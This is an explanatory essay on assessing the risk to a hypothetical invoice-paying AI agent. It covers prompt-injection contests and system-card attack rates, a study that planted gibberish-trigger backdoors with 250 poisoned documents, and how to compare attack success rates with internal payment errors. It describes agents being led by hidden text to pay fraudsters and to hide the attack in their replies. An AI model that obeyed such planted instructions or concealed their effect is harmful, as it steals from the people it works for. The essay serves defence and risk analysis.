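A larger contest gives lower figures, mainly because it counts every attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Participants planted text in material an agent would read, such as an email or a web page. An attempt succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply did not reveal the attack.

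Attacks succeeded against all 13 models. The success rate per try ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of tries throughout the contest, so attacks didn't become less likely to succeed once people had used up the obvious ideas. One family of very similar attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

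The invoice company can't apply these rates directly. Participants could see the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for single-exchange attacks. But the average includes beginners' attempts, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. A skilled fraudster with the same information would probably succeed more often than the average.

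The requirement to hide the attack also lowers the measured success rate. The most robust models carried out the harmful action about 1% to 3% of the time, but many of those attempts counted as failures because the final reply didn't meet the contest's conditions. The invoice company would still lose its €19,000 if the agent reported the payment afterwards, unless somebody read the report in time to stop it.

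The contest was only partly independent of the developers. Gray Swan ran it, but AI companies helped sponsor it and design the scenarios. Some of their employees also co-wrote the paper, as did staff of the UK and US government testing bodies. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, which at least made it harder for them to favour one.

### Figures from the 2026 system cards

The table's results for Anthropic's Claude models come from VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, an earlier VentureBeat article on Opus 4.6, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The results for Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's published report on how it tested a model.

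| Model | Test | Tries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6 (February)** | Restricted coding tasks, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| | Using a graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8 (May)** | Using a web browser, no safeguards | 1 | 31.5% |
| | The same, with safeguards | 1 | 0.5% |
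| **Claude Opus 5 (July)** | Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| | The same | 15 | 2.0% |
| **GPT-6 Astra (September)** | OpenAI's automated prompt injections | 1 | 0.21% |
| | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests, with safeguards | 15 | 8.5% |

Opus 4.6 seems either immune to attacks or very easy to fool, depending on the task. The company's agent reads invoices and orders payments, so the company should test its own agent or look for results on agents that use tools, rather than on coding tools or web browsers.

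The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra aren't directly comparable, even though both come from tests that allow 15 tries and use attacks from Gray Swan. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 20.0% in the comparison that Schneier on Security reproduces and 27.0% in the one that OpenAI published, so the two sets of attacks, or the ways of running them, must have differed. Opus 5 may well be harder to fool than Astra, but these figures can't show by how much.

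Comparisons between models are more reliable within a single test. On OpenAI's set, the attack success rate within 15 tries fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra, and on Anthropic's it fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Models have become more resistant to the kinds of attack in these benchmarks.

Astra's best result comes from OpenAI's automated test, but this result deserves the most caution. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and also used evaluations based on GPT-Red to measure prompt injection, so part of Astra's improvement may be familiarity with how GPT-Red attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed 3.77% of the indirect attacks in this kind of test. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, such percentages measure attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach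 in real use.

### Poisoned training data

For data poisoning, researchers usually count the documents an attacker would need rather than the attempts. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data to create a backdoor that made each model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 of these documents, but 100 weren't enough.

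The number of poisoned documents needed hardly depended on the amount of clean text. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of that text. These results suggest that an attacker wouldn't have to plant more documents to poison a bigger model, so an assessor who thinks of poisoning as a percentage could wrongly expect bigger models to be safer. In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers gave a finished model further training.

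The experiments began with the poisoned documents already in the training data, so they don't measure how likely an attacker is to get them there. Producing gibberish is also simpler than approving one accomplice's invoices, and many commercial models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. When Souly and colleagues planted a different backdoor and then gave the models more clean training, the backdoor became less reliable, by an amount that varied with how they had planted it.

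The invoice company is probably most exposed during the further training on its own invoices. If a contractor mislabels 250 of the 100,000 examples and a clerk checks 500 at random, there is about a 29% chance that she sees none of the false ones, even if she would recognise any she saw. Corrupting this particular agent could take more or fewer than 250 examples, so the company should treat the figure as a reason to check who supplies the examples, not as a safety limit.

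### How to read a success rate

Claude Opus 4.5 shows how far apart the figures for a single model can be:

| What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|
| **All tries in the public contest** | 0.5% |
| **Replays of attacks that had beaten at least one model in the contest** | 2.5% |
| **One try with a strong attack, in Gray Swan's benchmark** | 4.7% |
| **Contest scenarios that somebody beat at least once** | 35.1% |
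| **At least one success in 100 tries, in Gray Swan's benchmark** | 63% |

None of these figures is wrong. A developer could quote the first and a competitor the last, and a buyer who saw only the percentages would think that they disagreed about the model. Two success rates are comparable only if the tests match on these points:

- who attacked, including their skill, what they knew and what feedback they got
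- how many tries they had
- whether the rate counts tries, or scenarios with at least one success
- what the agent was doing and which safeguards were on
- what counted as a success, and who or what judged it

Chouldechova and colleagues found that published comparisons often break these rules. One study reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an established one. But its own method in effect had 392 attempts at each request, while the established one had a single attempt. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time.

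Many tests use a program or another model as a judge to decide whether an attack worked, and the judge's errors can also create a difference between systems where none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two systems. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but it tends to make different mistakes on each, so it reports success rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other. For payments, the company can avoid most of this problem by checking whether money would have left the account.

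They also found requests on lists of "harmful" prompts that no reasonable policy would forbid, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers them looks unsafe when it isn't. An invoice test could make the same mistake if it counted an attack as successful when the agent repeated the hidden instruction in its summary but still paid the right supplier.

More often, though, a test makes a system look safer than it is, usually because it uses a fixed set of old attacks, or because the attackers are weak, have little time, or get only one try each. A fixed set is still useful for checking that an update hasn't brought back an old weakness, but it is misleading to present the result as the agent's resistance to fraudsters, who can write new attacks.

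Differences between groups of attackers can make a defence appear harmful. In one scenario of the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, 9.3% of submissions beat Gemini 2.5 Flash without a filter and 23.8% beat it with one. This is probably because the people who attacked the two versions differed in skill or had already practised on the other one, rather than because the filter helped them.

A test can also find no successful attacks when the true success rate is above zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero against Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 scenarios. If attackers had a 0.5% chance of succeeding in each scenario, a test of that size would still find no successes about 52% of the time. At the 95% confidence level, the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, and this limit assumes the scenarios resemble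 what real attackers will do.

### Whether anyone can prevent prompt injection

OpenAI has said that prompt injection against AI browsers may never be fully "solved" (Nolan, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025). According to the website SuperAlign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has given a similar warning about models in general, because they can't reliably distinguish data from instructions.

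Better filters may not solve this, because a successful attack can look like an ordinary message. Some of the attacks that Nasr and colleagues found read like routine office procedures, and the filters couldn't have caught them without also blocking many honest messages. The invoice agent has the same problem, because both a fraudster and an honest supplier who has changed banks would write "Please use our new bank account."

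Testing also cannot prove that a defence works against every attack. As Nasr and colleagues point out, testers can at most try hard to break the defence and fail. The recent fall in attack success rates is real progress, but a fraudster who can keep trying may need only one success.

Developers mostly respond to these attacks by adding layers of defense. Digital Watch's *Inside OpenAI’s battle to protect AI from prompt injection attacks* lists OpenAI's layers as safety training, automated monitoring and protections in the surrounding system. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* says a 1% attack success rate in Anthropic's tests against an adaptive attacker is still a meaningful risk. It also mentions FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses information flow control, which restricts what a system may do with data based on where the data came from.

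Unlike the others, this last kind of protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. A similar approach makes the agent choose its actions before it reads anything untrusted. Nasr and colleagues left such designs out of their tests because the attacks could not have succeeded in most of the scenarios. They add that the designs suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful.

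Paying invoices is a fairly suitable task because the company could fix the steps in advance: read the amount, look up the supplier's confirmed account, and pay. Hidden text could then no longer redirect the money to a stranger, although it might still make the agent misread €1,840 as €18,400. The warnings that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection are convincing about the model itself, but the company can still prevent some of the thefts that a fooled model could cause.

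### An estimate for the invoice agent

Suppose the agent can still pay unconfirmed accounts, and each doctored invoice has a 0.5% chance of making it pay a fraudster. This matches the rate per try for Claude Opus 4.5 in the public contest, but nobody has measured the rate on this agent. For a campaign of 50 tries, one every working day for ten weeks, the formula gives about a 22% chance of success.

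Because the tries aren't really independent, the company should put a range around that figure:

| Estimate | Assumption | Chance that a campaign succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | One fraudster in ten has a method that works 5% of the time, and the others' methods never work. | 9% |
| **Central** | Every try has a 0.5% chance. | 22% |
| **High** | The fraudster learns, and his chance rises from 0.5% to 2% after 25 tries. | 47% |

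The company can improve on these guesses by testing a copy of the agent that can't move real money. The copy should have the same tools and safeguards as the real one, and the testers should know how the safeguards work. If they make 600 varied tries without a success, the company can be about 95% confident that the success rate for attackers like them is below 0.5%. Sending the same text 600 times would show much less. The result applies only to the version tested, so the company should repeat the test when the developer updates the model.

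Limiting the number of tries may help more than improving the model. Halving the success rate per try would cut the central estimate from 22% to about 12%, while stopping each campaign after 10 tries would cut it to about 5%. But the company can only stop a campaign if it notices the failed tries and links them to the same fraudster, who can easily open a new email account for each one.

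## Ranking attacks against internal failures

To rank attacks alongside its agent's own errors, the invoice company has to combine how often each happens with how much each costs. It needs one severity scale for both, or "High" will mean different things for attacks and errors.

### Overpayments and thefts on one scale

Money is the obvious measure for comparing losses caused by an agent that makes payments. The company should count what it and its suppliers ultimately lose, not the amount paid out. If the agent pays an honest supplier €18,400 instead of €1,840, the supplier will usually return the difference, but a fraudster will keep the money. When a loss is hard to price, such as a leak of suppliers' bank details, the team can give a rough range and explain how it chose that range.

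Suppose the agent made five serious overpayments in its first year. After refunds, each cost an average of €3,000 in staff time and money that never came back:

5 overpayments × €3,000 = €15,000 a year

For attacks, the company's central estimates are two campaigns a year and a 22.2% chance that a campaign of 50 tries succeeds. A fraudster who finds a text that works will probably use it again. If he sends an invoice for €20,000 every working day and nobody notices for three weeks, he collects 15 payments, or €300,000:

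2 campaigns × 22.2% × €300,000 ≈ €133,000 a year

Attacks therefore rank first, with almost nine times the expected loss. But an assessor could easily reach the opposite result by treating each campaign as one try for one payment:

2 campaigns × 0.5% × €20,000 = €200 a year

The 0.5% chance of success per try and the €20,000 limit are both correct, but it is a mistake to assume that the fraudster will send only one email or stop after his first success.

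The €133,000 is a very rough estimate. The low estimates for campaigns and success (0.2 a year and 9%) give €5,400, and the high ones (10 a year and 47%) give €1.4 million, though the company would surely switch the agent off before losing that much. Five overpayments in one year are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a long-run average of about two to 12 a year, which would cost roughly €5,000 to €35,000. Because the ranges for the two risks overlap, the company can't be certain which is larger.

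### The break-even attempt rate

The number of campaigns is the weakest of the estimates. The company can treat it as unknown and work out how high it would have to be for the two risks to be equal:

break-even rate = €15,000 ÷ (22.2% × €300,000) ≈ 0.23 campaigns a year

Attacks rank higher if campaigns come more often than that, or about once every four and a half years.

This is a form of break-even analysis. The IADC Lexicon reproduces a US Department of Homeland Security definition, in which analysts calculate the lowest threat probability at which a security policy's benefits exceed its costs. Decision-makers then consider whether they believe the actual probability is higher.

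Judging whether the rate is above 0.23 campaigns a year is easier than estimating the rate itself, because very different estimates lead to the same decision. An expert who expects one campaign a year and another who expects eight would both put attacks first. The company also has some direct evidence on whether the rate is above 0.23. Fraudsters used to run two campaigns a year against its clerks, so the rate would be below 0.23 only if fewer than about one in nine of those fraudsters turned to the agent.

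The threshold depends on the other estimates, so the company should check how much it changes when they do. A 9% chance of success raises it to about 0.56 campaigns a year, and a 47% chance lowers it to about 0.11. Even with a 9% chance and €35,000 of overpayments, the threshold is 1.3, still below the central estimate of two. At the low estimate of 0.2 campaigns, attacks would cost about €13,300 a year and rank just behind overpayments.

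Security analysts have used the same approach for much larger decisions. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, studied a proposed US rule on the documents people need at land borders. They could not estimate how much terrorism the rule would prevent, so they calculated how much it would have to prevent to be worth its cost. Using a standard estimate of the risk, they found that the rule would have to cut expected losses from terrorism by 7% to 13%, or by 14% to 26% if the true risk was half as large. They warn that such an analysis does not predict whether a rule will achieve the reduction it needs.

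Sometimes the threshold is so extreme that a rough estimate is enough. According to *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, the increase in US security spending would be cost-effective only if it stopped 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, that would otherwise have succeeded and caused $100 million in damage each. At $1 billion per attack, the threshold falls to 167 a year. One could reasonably question the assumed damage, but it would have to be far higher to change the conclusion.

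### How a payment cap reverses the order

Suppose the company now limits what the agent can pay to new accounts. Until a clerk has confirmed an account by telephone, payments to it count towards a total of €20,000 for all unconfirmed accounts together. The limit has to be a shared one, because a fraudster could otherwise open 15 accounts. A successful campaign now costs €20,000 instead of €300,000:

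2 campaigns × 22.2% × €20,000 ≈ €8,900 a year

Overpayments, still at €15,000, now rank first, although fraudsters are just as active and the model is just as easy to fool. Each entry in the register should therefore list the safeguards its estimate depends on. If someone later raises the cap to help a department that uses many new suppliers, the old ranking no longer applies.

The break-even rate also rises, to about 3.4 campaigns a year, which is well inside the company's range of 0.2 to 10. Comparing the rate with this threshold therefore no longer makes the decision easy. At 10 campaigns a year, attacks would cost about €44,000 and rank first again. The company would have to revise the estimate if fraudsters learned to talk the clerk into confirming their accounts.

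### Expected loss and rare catastrophes

Suppose all 400 payments in one day go to the wrong accounts because an update has garbled the supplier database or an administrator has tampered with it. The team thinks this might happen once in 200 years and cost €3 million. The expected loss is €15,000 a year, the same as for ordinary overpayments. The company can absorb five overpayments without much trouble, but losing €3 million in a day could put it out of business.

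Averages are also misleading for the doctored invoices. Before the cap, the average loss would be €133,000 a year, but if campaigns come independently, about 64% of years would have no successful campaign and the rest would each cost at least €300,000.

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) proposes simulating the whole range of possible losses and setting reserves by a figure such as the 95% value at risk, the loss that a company would not exceed in 95% of years. This figure is a better guide than the average to how much money the company should keep in reserve, but it can miss rare losses. An event with a 0.5% chance of happening in a year lies entirely within the other 5%, so its 95% value at risk is zero.

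| Risk | Events a year | Cost of each | Expected loss a year | Range of expected loss | 95% value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The agent overpays suppliers** | 5 | €3,000 | €15,000 | €5,000 to €35,000 | €27,000 |
| **Doctored invoices, before the cap** | 0.44 | €300,000 | €133,000 | €5,400 to €1.4 million | €600,000 |
| **Doctored invoices, after the cap** | 0.44 | €20,000 | €8,900 | €360 to €94,000 | €40,000 |
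| **A day's payments go astray** | 0.005 | €3 million | €15,000 | Too little evidence | €0 |

For the doctored invoices, "events" are successful campaigns. Sorting the register by any of the last columns does not put the lost day first, so the company should decide, when it sets its risk criteria, how large a single loss it could survive. Any entry that could exceed that amount then gets attention regardless of its average.

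The "once in 200 years" estimate is also suspect. The National Academies explain in their discussion of floods that 50 to 100 years of river records give only very uncertain estimates of a 1,000-year event, and a payment agent may have just one year of records. The company can still protect itself against the lost day without knowing how likely it is, for example by asking its bank to hold any batch in which many suppliers' accounts have changed at once.

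### Why risk matrices misrank

Many organisations skip this arithmetic and use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis, severity on the other, and a rating or colour in each cell. Louis Anthony Cox, who criticised multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence, published an equally critical article about risk matrices in the same year.

Cox objects that a single matrix cell can contain very different risks. Suppose one cell covers events that happen between once in 10 years and once a year and cost between €100,000 and €1 million. The expected annual loss for a risk in that cell could be anywhere from €10,000 to €1 million. Talbot quotes Cox as saying that typical matrices can correctly compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, less than 10% in one example.

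Matrices can also put risks in the wrong order. For example, a simple matrix might divide likelihood at 50% a year and severity at €150,000. It rates a risk Low if it is below both thresholds, High if it is above both, and Medium otherwise.

| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duplicate payments** | 70% | €15,000 | €10,500 | Medium |
| **A supplier's padded bills** | 40% | €105,000 | €42,000 | Low |
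| **Tampered records** | 5% | €210,000 | €10,500 | Medium |

The padded bills cost four times as much as either of the others but get the lowest rating. Both comparisons between a Medium and a Low risk are wrong here, whereas tossing a coin would get one of them right on average. Cox warned that a matrix can be worse than random in this way.

A risk matrix is most likely to misrank risks when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that frequent events do little harm and rare ones do a lot. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's proof, notes that misranking is less likely, but still possible, when the two are independent. A register of everyday misreadings and occasional large thefts has this negative correlation, so a matrix is a poor tool for ranking attacks against failures.

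Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, defends matrices as very effective for getting quick results in a workshop and for presenting data. He also objects that the table of consequences in Cox's article was a poor example. Better definitions would prevent some errors, but expected losses of €10,000 and €1 million would still share a cell if the bands were that wide. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, say a matrix can help people discuss which risks are high and which are low, but they also draw attention to the problem of negative correlation. The invoice company could use a matrix to show its results to the board, as long as it has ranked the risks by their numbers first.

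### Whether attacks deserve extra weight

Some people would rank attacks above internal failures with the same expected harm, because attackers adapt, repeat what works and can exploit the same weakness in every copy of a model.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven AI agents on 1,024 tasks. The original prompt injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of the tasks. When the attacker could revise each injection up to 64 times, they succeeded on 31% of tasks against the most resistant agent, Sonnet 5, and on 95% against the least resistant, Kimi K2. For attacks that had to change something in an application, which are the most similar to making a payment, the success rate was about 8% against Sonnet 5 but 82% or more against four of the other agents.

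Attackers also benefit from repeated tries and from reusing successful attacks on other models. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks that had succeeded against the most robust models, 44% to 81% of them worked on other models. A fraudster who finds text that fools one company's agent may therefore be able to rob many companies in the same week.

But the company has already counted most of this by using 50 tries and 15 payments instead of one of each. If it then doubles the result because attacks are repeatable, it counts the repetition twice. If it thinks it has underestimated how fast fraudsters learn, it should raise the 22.2% and say why, so that a colleague can check the new figure.

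Internal failures can also hit many people at once. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes an algorithm that the US state of Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care people with disabilities received. Mistakes in the algorithm led to wrong calculations for more than 19% of the people in the programme. Neither the agency nor the software supplier found the mistakes until a lawsuit forced them to look. Nobody was trying to cause harm, but the same errors recurred in many cases, much as a successful attack would.

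Correlation matters more to an insurer or a model developer than to the invoice company. If 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing €300,000 in a year, the expected total is €3 million whether or not their losses are related. If the losses are unrelated, the total will usually be fairly close to €3 million. If all the companies use the same model and one text fools every copy, the total is zero in most years and €300 million in a bad year. A company with a single agent faces the same expected loss in both cases, although its insurer may charge it more when losses are correlated.

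The case for giving attacks extra weight is strongest when considering a safeguard, because fraudsters, unlike typing errors, may respond to it. Even then, it's better to estimate that response than to multiply the weight of all attacks by some factor, because nobody could explain why the factor should be two rather than five.

### Whether to follow incident counts

A second position is that the company should base its spending on past incidents. If most AI incidents so far have been internal failures, it should spend most of its money on preventing them.

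Evidence for this view comes from In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies and analysed 169 publicly reported AI incidents from between 1988 and 2021. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 95% of them did not involve an attacker. That figure is now out of date, because the analysis was finished before ChatGPT was released and long before companies let agents handle payments.

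More recent counts draw on the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports. They give very different answers:

| Analysis | Incidents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Brennen, on In-Q-Tel's work** | 169 from 1988 to 2021 | 95% without an attacker |
| **Hoffmann** | A random sample of 200 | 89 involved an AI failure |
| **Huwyler** | 133 from May to November 2025 | 61% misuse, 27% unreliable outputs, 5% supply chain |
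| **AI Incident Database, with MIT's categories** | 988 | 560 unintentional, 416 intentional, 12 other |

Huwyler's "misuse" category includes deepfakes and disinformation, in which the AI system is the criminal's tool, as well as prompt injection, which is an attack on the AI system itself. The 61% therefore doesn't show how many incidents were attacks on AI systems, and the difference between the first row and the third does not mean that attacks became dominant. Huwyler's paper is also inconsistent, because its description of the method names unreliable outputs and bias as the most common failures, while its results put misuse far ahead.

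The "intentional" incidents in the database are just as mixed. Only 76 of the 988 fall under privacy and security, the category that includes attacks on AI systems, and some of those are accidental leaks. Hoffmann found that most recorded attacks took place in experiments and did no real harm. These databases therefore contain many cases of people using AI to commit fraud, but very few of the kind relevant to the invoice company, in which someone commits fraud against an AI system.

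The trend over time is also hard to interpret. MIT, which runs a tracker based on the same database, reports that the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025. But the rise may partly reflect news coverage, since systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents, and a fake video of a politician is much more newsworthy than a misread invoice. The tracker's labels are also assigned by a language model. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with two human experts on 10 incidents, which is too few to measure small errors in the trend.

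Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count mixes how often people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often each use causes harm. An event must also pass six filters to enter a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it. The report must then be picked up by the database and judged to be in scope.

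Small differences at each filter multiply into a large one. Suppose deepfake scams have an 80% chance of passing each of the six filters, and an agent's payment errors have a 50% chance. About 26% of the scams would reach the database but only 1.6% of the errors. Scams would then look almost 17 times as common, relative to errors, as they really are. The bias could also favour failures over attacks, because a company that loses money to an invoice doctored with hidden text may never find the text, or may prefer not to tell anyone.

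Database entries can represent very different amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The 12 entries they found from 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, while the two from 2024 represented one case each.

Other sources point to the same limits. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that news coverage of individual AI incidents will decline as AI becomes routine, even if the incidents continue. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), NASA says the voluntary reports collected by its long-running aviation reporting system can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen.

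Mengesha and colleagues suggest asking a precise question in the form "Among these subjects, exposed in this way, how many events happen in this period?" The company can answer this question for its own errors, since it made five serious overpayments on 100,000 invoices in a year. For attacks, it would need to know how many companies use payment agents and how many of them have lost money to doctored invoices, and nobody publishes either number. Public counts are useful for spotting risks missing from the register and as a minimum for how much harm has occurred, but they are not base rates for this agent.

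Mengesha and colleagues also recommend giving no estimate when experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The company's range for the uncapped attack, €5,400 to €1.4 million, is wider than that. The company can still use the break-even rate, because it can rank the two risks without relying on the €133,000 figure.

### Whether to ignore the cause

The third position is that the company should rank each entry by how bad the result would be and how easily the company can prevent it, rather than keep arguing about intent.

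According to the Heritage Foundation's *Risk Assessment and Risk Management*, Michael Chertoff, then the US Secretary of Homeland Security, chose to concentrate first on threats with catastrophic consequences, even when the targets were somewhat less vulnerable than others. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, applies similar reasoning to AI. Even after 6,000 failed attacks, he advises against deploying a system in which a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, and says that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

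This works well for the lost day because the remedy is the same whether an update or an administrator changed the account numbers, and the company can't estimate either likelihood with any confidence. It also works for cheap safeguards, since deciding on a €500 change doesn't justify a week of estimating.

Ranking risks by severity and ease of prevention, without considering likelihood, works less well for a company that can't afford every safeguard. With enough imagination, a team can find a disastrous outcome for almost any component, so it needs some idea of likelihood to choose between them. Ease of prevention also depends on the cause. Training clerks to type more carefully won't deter a fraudster, and a fraudster who is blocked by one safeguard may just find another route.

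The most defensible ranking draws on each position. It puts losses the company couldn't survive first, whatever their cause, and ranks the rest by expected loss, with the ranges shown. The cause of a loss affects the estimates through the number of tries and the attacker's likely response, but it shouldn't otherwise raise an entry's rank.

### Safeguards that affect both

Choosing which safeguard to buy depends on more than the size of the risk, because one safeguard can change the value of another. Suppose a better filter would halve the success rate per try, from 0.5% to 0.25%. The filter would save about €62,000 a year without the cap, but about €4,200 with it. Comparing every invoice with the order might halve overpayments and save €7,500 a year, with or without the cap. If all three cost the same, the company should buy the cap first, then the comparison, then the filter. A team that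 ranked the safeguards only once, before buying any, would have put the filter second.

Many safeguards also affect attacks and failures differently:

| Safeguard | Effect on the agent's errors | Effect on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Comparing invoices with orders** | Catches most large misreadings | Stops invoices for goods that nobody ordered |
| **A second model that checks each payment** | Catches errors that the two models don't share | Helps less if the same text fools both |
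| **A cap on unconfirmed accounts** | Little effect; may delay honest new suppliers | Limits each theft, but an attacker can use up the cap |
| **Rereading an invoice until the result makes sense** | Fewer failed payments | Gives hidden text several tries per email |
| **Explaining to senders why an invoice failed** | Honest suppliers correct their mistakes sooner | Tells a fraudster what to change |
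| **Freezing a supplier after suspicious invoices** | May stop payments to an honest supplier | Ends a campaign early, but an attacker can get a rival frozen |

The first two are examples of redundancy, which Hoffmann recommends for AI systems because developers should assume that an attacker can compromise some part of them. An important decision should therefore rest on more than one input. This also limits the damage when a part fails by itself. It works best when the inputs are of different kinds. If a stranger has hidden text in an invoice, a second model reading the invoice will read that text too, but the order in the company's own database can't contain it.

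Rereading is a sensible way to reduce errors, but it can also help an attacker. Suppose the agent reads each difficult invoice up to five times and acts on the first result that seems complete. If every reading gives the hidden text a new 0.5% chance of success, a campaign of 50 emails becomes 250 tries, and its chance of success rises from 22% to about 71%. With the cap in place, the expected loss from attacks would more than triple, to about €28,600 a year, and attacks would again rank above overpayments. The company could avoid this by sending an invoice to a clerk after one failed reading.

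Defences against attackers can also make the agent less useful. Hoffmann points out that restrictions meant to prevent a model from writing phishing emails will probably block some ordinary emails too, because the model can't detect the sender's intent. Similarly, a strict invoice filter would block some legitimate invoices. The company should add the cost of those late payments to the register so that it doesn't overstate the filter's benefit.

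An attacker can even use a safeguard to cause harm. Hoffmann describes people on TikTok who mass-reported posts by members of minority groups to get the automatic moderation to remove the posts. An extortionist could do the same to the invoice company by sending obviously fake invoices in a supplier's name until the agent freezes the real supplier. A clerk should be able to lift the freeze quickly after calling the supplier on a number the company already has.

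Adding a human check doesn't always help either. Hoffmann describes a language-testing organisation whose software flagged 97% of recordings as possible cheating. Two staff members had to agree before a result became invalid, but the reviewers still rejected more than half of the flagged tests, and the UK government cancelled thousands of visas. The invoice company can test its reviewers by mixing a few known misreadings and doctored invoices into their work. If they catch the misreadings but approve the doctored invoices, the company should count the review as a safeguard against errors only.
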